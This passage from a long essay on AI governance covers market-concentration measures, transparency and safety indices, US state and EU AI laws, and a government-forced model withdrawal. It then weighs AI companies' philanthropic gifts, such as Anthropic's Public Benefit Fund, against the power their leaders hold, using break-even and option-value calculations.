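In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a correction for stakes like these. If one company owns part of a rival without controlling it, the index rises by the size of the stake multiplied by both companies' market shares. For Google's 13.4% of Anthropic, with market share measured by chatbot website visits, that is 0.134 × 27.5 × 9, or about 33 points. The correction is small because it covers only Google's reduced motive to take customers from Anthropic, and not the much greater power Google has as one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Marciniak makes a similar point about customers,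 who may choose among several models without realising that all depend on the same cloud provider.

### Scores for transparency and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which in 2025 added questions and covered xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time.

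Companies that release open-weight models are not always open in other ways. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to earn a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure effort.

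For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. The areas were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

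As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, these grades do not certify that any particular model is safe. They also do not show what customers do with it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the panel criticised Anthropic, which led the ranking, for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He argued that even such a use would not cross the company's limits because a person had made the final decision.

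### What the scores leave out

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is calculated only from market shares. Five AI companies with a fifth of the market each would score 2,000 whether each had a board that could dismiss its chief executive or a founder whom nobody could remove, and whether they opposed one another in politics or all funded the same super PAC.

A model that a company uses only internally has no market share, but exclusive access to such a model is one of the main dangers in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups. The safety index grades governance, but a single letter grade doesn't show who could stop a release. Finding out how much power a company's leaders have still requires examining its charter, contracts and political spending.

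### State laws that make companies disclose more

Most American laws on frontier AI require companies to disclose what they are doing rather than limit what they may do.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Mostly reveals |
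| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mostly reveals |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Mostly reveals, with an outside check |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU | Document every model; test the most capable ones and reduce their risks | Reveals and limits |
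| EU Digital Markets Act | Very large platforms that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" | Let rivals connect to their platforms, stop favouring their own services | Limits |
| Federal framework for early access | Companies that agree to take part | Give the government access up to 30 days before a release | Voluntary on paper |

California's law relies on disclosure, but the state can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary. The company can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic rewrote its policy on pausing in February 2026, but it must publish and explain the change. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders know least about.

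In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than California's law. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones.

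The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Epoch reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit.

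Older laws can be more expensive to break. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general used consumer-protection law and modelled their case on one New Mexico brought against Meta before Meta settled for up to $18 billion.

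### European rules and competition cases

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $45 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.35 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

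The Digital Markets Act regulates gatekeepers, companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that control access to customers. They may not rank their own services above competitors', and they need consent to combine people's data across services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. The Act does not list AI models among the services it covers, so it affects AI mainly through the search engines, operating systems and app stores that companies use to promote their own chatbots.

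Competition cases often depend on how a judge defines the market. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly. The commission had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta had few rivals. Boasberg thought TikTok and YouTube also competed for people's time, and with those included, Meta no longer looked like a monopolist.

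The government did better against Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand before the ruling.

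Regulators have had less effect on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation. In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The report did not require the companies to change anything.

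### How one executive gained power over releases

The US president has acted largely without Congress. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to the most capable models, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

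The government had a serious reason to intervene, since it feared people could use Anthropic's models for cyberattacks. It also acted much faster than it could have by passing a new law. The withdrawal is the clearest example so far of outsiders stopping a leading AI company from offering a model, and neither Anthropic's trust nor METR's staff can do that.

But it also moved power from a few executives to the head of a government. Companies cannot easily tell what would make the next model unacceptable, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's demands at the time. Nobody has shown that this dispute affected the decision, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the criteria remain secret. A chief executive who needs the government's goodwill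 for an upcoming launch may avoid criticising the president.

Hashim and Irwin reported that the new Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, to set up a federal system for reporting AI incidents.

Congress could let officials delay a dangerous model but limit their discretion by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. State attorneys general already face some of these limits, because they must persuade a judge before they can make a company pay.

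### Whether regulation protects the biggest companies

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals find it harder to afford compliance. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an idea now known as regulatory capture. Critics of AI regulation saw an example in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models.

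That hearing was the first of six analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Leach found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that participants dismissed alternative approaches as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This is good evidence of whom senators heard, but not that the companies got the laws they wanted. People from the industry can also be among its strongest critics. Helen Toner, who testified at the last hearing, was one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

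The revenue thresholds in the state laws address much of the worry about compliance costs. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company just above the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.01% from one with $45 billion. The burden is heavier for a medium-sized developer than for a giant, while a start-up below the threshold avoids most of it. Even for the medium-sized developer, $5 million is very little compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, 10,000 times as much.

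The thresholds may exempt too many companies. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could develop a dangerous model before it had any revenue.

The objection is stronger against the EU AI Act, whose duties do not depend on revenue. The strictest ones depend on how much computing was used in training, so they can apply to a developer with far less money than Google. But the Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, which helps smaller developers that release them.

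Public spending could lower the main barrier more directly. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would give university researchers and others access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. Marciniak argues that universities need such resources to check companies' claims without depending on those companies. A public cluster would still be tiny next to OpenAI's, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

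The informal federal system probably favours large companies more than any state law does. Anthropic and OpenAI can send lawyers and executives to Washington when officials object to a model. A start-up may not know whom to call, and losing its only product for three weeks could put it out of business.

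## How to weigh gifts against power

Laws and competitors only partly restrain the leaders of AI companies, so people still have to judge how far a company's gifts make up for the power that remains. A company can often make the gifts without holding that power, so adding up the good the gifts do and subtracting something for the power wrongly treats the two as inseparable.

### Whether the benefit can come without the power

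Suppose a founder gives $1 billion to an independent charity and cannot take it back. The charity's trustees decide how to spend the money, perhaps on bed nets, and the founder keeps little influence beyond the trustees' gratitude and their hope of another gift. If the founder instead puts the money in a fund and keeps control of it, the fund may buy the same nets, but anyone who wants a grant next year has a reason to keep the founder happy. In that case, keeping control gives the founder more power without providing any more nets. Control may still be useful if the founder knows the field better than any trustee would, but then the founder should be able to explain what that knowledge adds.

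Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is closer to the donor-controlled kind. Anthropic owns it, and days after announcing the plan in October, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). An LLC can switch between kinds of giving no matter who owns it, so Anthropic could hand the fund to independent trustees and the public would lose very little.

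Free products differ in the same way. Google can't take back scientists' copies of the AlphaFold database, whereas SpaceX can switch off Starlink. Free chatbots fall in between because users can switch to a rival. Lechterman (2020) notes in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* that philosophers in Pettit's tradition accept competition between benefactors as a partial protection against domination.

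Separating money from power is not always an improvement. If the OpenAI Foundation kept its stake in OpenAI but gave up its right to appoint the company's board, control would probably pass to investors or managers, who have less of a duty to the public than a charity does.

In other cases the power would exist without the gift. Anthropic's founders get their votes from their special share, so a charity that turned down the fund's money wouldn't change those votes. We only need to weigh a gift against power that the gift adds, or that people tolerate because of it.

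### A break-even calculation

A consequentialist, who judges choices by their results, would compare the gift's value, *G*, with the expected harm from the power behind it. If that power raises the chance of losing self-government by *p*, and the loss would do harm *L*, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. This exceeds the gift's value when *p* is greater than *G*/*L*.

The shares in Anthropic's fund were worth about $70 billion at the offering price and about $75 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If losing self-government would cost $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year, then a gift *G* of $74 billion equals about 0.25% of that loss. The gift would break even if the power behind it raised the chance of the loss by about 0.25 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.25%.

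The answer depends heavily on *L* and on the additional share, which is the part of the gift that gives people something they would not otherwise have had. The table shows the break-even increase in percentage points.

| Cost of the loss | All of the gift is additional | Half is additional | A tenth is additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| $30 trillion | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
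| $300 trillion | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.0025 |

The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and none of these assumptions is absurd. A loss of $30 trillion comes to about $88,000 per American, or around $3,000 a year for thirty years. Many people would want far more than that to give up elections and independent courts, and the loss would be larger still if it covered the whole world.

Several things can reduce the additional share. A tax-deducted gift replaces some public revenue. The Conversationalist (2019) reports a story Rob Reich told on a panel, in which a junior employee told the financier George Soros that roughly half the money in his foundation belonged to the public. Lechterman argues that free health services can also let a government put off building its own. He quotes the charity evaluator GiveWell, which admitted in 2016 that it had "little sense" of how serious this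 problem was for its top-rated bed-net charity. Anthropic says that helping workers harmed by AI may take bolder steps than the $200 million it has already committed, and that its fund could pay for them. That would be useful, but it would partly make up for harm that Anthropic's products had helped cause.

*G* is uncertain too, because the dollar value of a gift doesn't measure the good it does. *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman 2025) uses $5,000 as an illustrative cost of saving a life. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before anyone spent $74 billion, but if the money saved a million people and we valued each life at $1 million, *G* would be $1 trillion and the threshold would rise to 3.3 percentage points.

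The gift can also grow along with the power it is supposed to offset. If Anthropic's share price rose to $124.50 and its board made the first optional addition of shares, the fund would hold about $148 billion, which would double the threshold. But Anthropic would then be worth about $2 trillion, and its leaders would probably have more power.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance of catastrophic harm that one company's power adds. The experts who put the chance of such harm from centralised power at 18% were counting every source of that danger. If a careful company keeps a reckless rival out of the lead, *p* could even be negative. We therefore can't use this calculation to decide whether to welcome the gift. But defenders who cite the billions a company will give away have supplied only one of the numbers, and critics who say no gift could offset the danger are also guessing.

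### Why irreversible losses deserve extra weight

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why an irreversible choice calls for extra caution when we may soon know more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the 1974 model with a piece of land that someone can preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development is permanent, and the decision-maker learns how much each use will be worth before the second period.

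Suppose a dam is equally likely to be worth $100 million more than the untouched valley or $80 million less. Building it now gains $10 million on average. Someone who waits until the dam's value is known can choose to build it only in the first case, which gains $50 million on average. The $40 million difference is the option value of waiting. Building now makes sense only if the dam would earn more than $40 million in the meantime.

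If *P* and *D* are the later values of preserving and developing, and E means the average over all possible outcomes, the option value is

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

The value of keeping a decision open is never negative, because on average people choose at least as well after learning the facts as before. It does not depend on anyone being afraid of risk, but it disappears if waiting brings no new information.

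Giving a few people permanent control of an important technology is like building the dam. The public may learn a lot about AI companies in the next few years, for instance from the evaluators who now work inside some of them. If accepting a gift on the donor's terms closes off a choice worth *O*, the gift must be worth more than *p* × *L* + *O*. In the example above, an option value (*O*) of $37 billion would halve the break-even point, from about 0.25 to about 0.12 percentage points.

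Delay can also cause permanent losses, as when a child dies of malaria while officials wait for better evidence. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. Option value is therefore a better argument for refusing permanent terms than for refusing money. Charities could accept Anthropic's grants now, for example, while investors press for the founders' special votes to expire after ten years unless other shareholders renew them.

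### Whether political equality has a price

Some people refuse to weigh gifts against power because they think political equality should not be traded for any benefit. Democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes, even when the buyer and seller would both be better off. Rawls gave the basic liberties a similar priority over economic gains, at least in societies with the means to secure them. Saunders-Hastings is less absolute. She thinks we must judge philanthropy by its wider political consequences as well as its benefits. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes her as calling control of common concerns by the very rich "presumptively objectionable", which implies that a strong enough reason could justify it.

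Lechterman considers the objection to his view that equal status is little use to someone dying of malaria. He responds with a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which people in severe poverty tended to describe powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their main concerns, ahead of physical pain. He concludes that many would accept a shorter life to be free of some kinds of domination. But the survey also recorded resentment of local authorities, which differs from resentment of foreign donors. The survey is weak evidence that people would turn down a donor's bed net, and even weaker evidence that parents would refuse one for a child.

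People dying of preventable diseases also have claims on us. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while their neighbours build a fence around it. He thinks a volunteer who would make no difference to the fence should rescue children instead. He adapts the case from one by the philosopher Peter Singer, who told the Associated Press that AI fortunes offer a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Freiman also cites the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it would be "grotesque" to refuse to help poor people on the grounds that the real problem is the system that makes them poor.

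This argument is convincing for ordinary donors. It is less convincing for a billionaire, who could pay for an entire political reform, and it does not show that donors should get to be in charge. But Lechterman warns that when rich people pay for political reform, their money can leave poorer people unheard.

Gifts are also hard to weigh against power because the people who gain from a gift are often not the ones whose political equality it threatens. *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* points out that the world's poorest people cannot vote in the donor's country, and that the United States was spending only about 1.2% of its federal budget on foreign aid. Moving a donor's money to the American treasury would give a family in Malawi no more say and probably less help. A commenter on the essay counters that communities should govern the decisions that affect them. *Philanthropy and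 the All Affected Principle* distinguishes between serving beneficiaries' interests and giving them control over how donors serve those interests. A donor can do both by letting recipients choose how to spend the money.

Refusing ever to trade citizens' equal say for the benefits of a gift is hard to defend if it means letting people die to prevent a tiny increase in a donor's influence. But those who hold this view are right that a donor cannot resolve the objection just by giving more, because citizens who lose an equal say still have a complaint when the money goes to someone else.

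### When distrust is warranted

How much distrust someone deserves depends on how much power they hold, whether others can reverse its effects, whether outsiders can see how they use it, and who can stop them. These factors can partly offset one another. A judge has a lot of power over the people in court, for example, but gives reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn the decision.

| | AlphaFold database | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Unreleased models used inside leading AI companies |
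|---|---|---|---|
| How much power | Little | The power to distribute more than $70 billion | Potentially very great, though no company has a decisive lead |
| How reversible | Scientists can keep their copies | Anthropic can correct a bad grant policy, but recipients may come to depend on the money | Nobody may be able to undo a serious cyberattack or a seizure of power |
| How visible | Anyone can inspect the data | Unclear until Anthropic explains how it will run the fund | Mostly hidden, though evaluators see some of it |
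| Who can stop it | Users can ignore it or switch to other data | Anthropic's board | Mainly the companies' own leaders |
| Distrust warranted | Slight | Moderate | Strong |

Scientists have little reason to fear the AlphaFold database itself. A scientist who slightly distrusts it checks for outdated entries and doesn't assume that Alphabet will share its next tool.

Anthropic's promise not to use the fund's shares for political giving removes one danger. But charities, researchers and displaced workers could all come to depend on the company's decisions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly for Anthropic. Independent trustees, published grants and a spending timetable would give people reason to distrust the company much less, and Anthropic could adopt all three without giving more money.

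Every leading company's use of unreleased models warrants strong distrust, though the companies differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but a company can use a model internally without releasing it. At Meta and SpaceX, one man has the final say. Because the damage might be permanent, outsiders need checks that work before a company uses a dangerous model. They can ask for these checks without believing that any chief executive plans to seize power.

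### The cost of too much distrust

Distrust can lead people to refuse useful gifts. At Freiman's illustrative price of $5,000 per life saved, a charity that turned down $50 million for bed nets would forgo saving about 10,000 lives, unless another donor replaced the money. A group that monitors AI companies has a better reason to refuse their money, because its work depends on its independence. But if every such group refused and could not find other donors, fewer people would be watching the companies. An irrevocable, multi-year grant with published terms would reduce the donor's influence and do much less harm than refusing the money.

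Critics can also lose useful checks by rejecting a compromise. When Congress refused to charter John D. Rockefeller's foundation, it lost his offer to give outsiders, including senior public officials, a veto over the trustees. The charter he got from New York contained no such veto.
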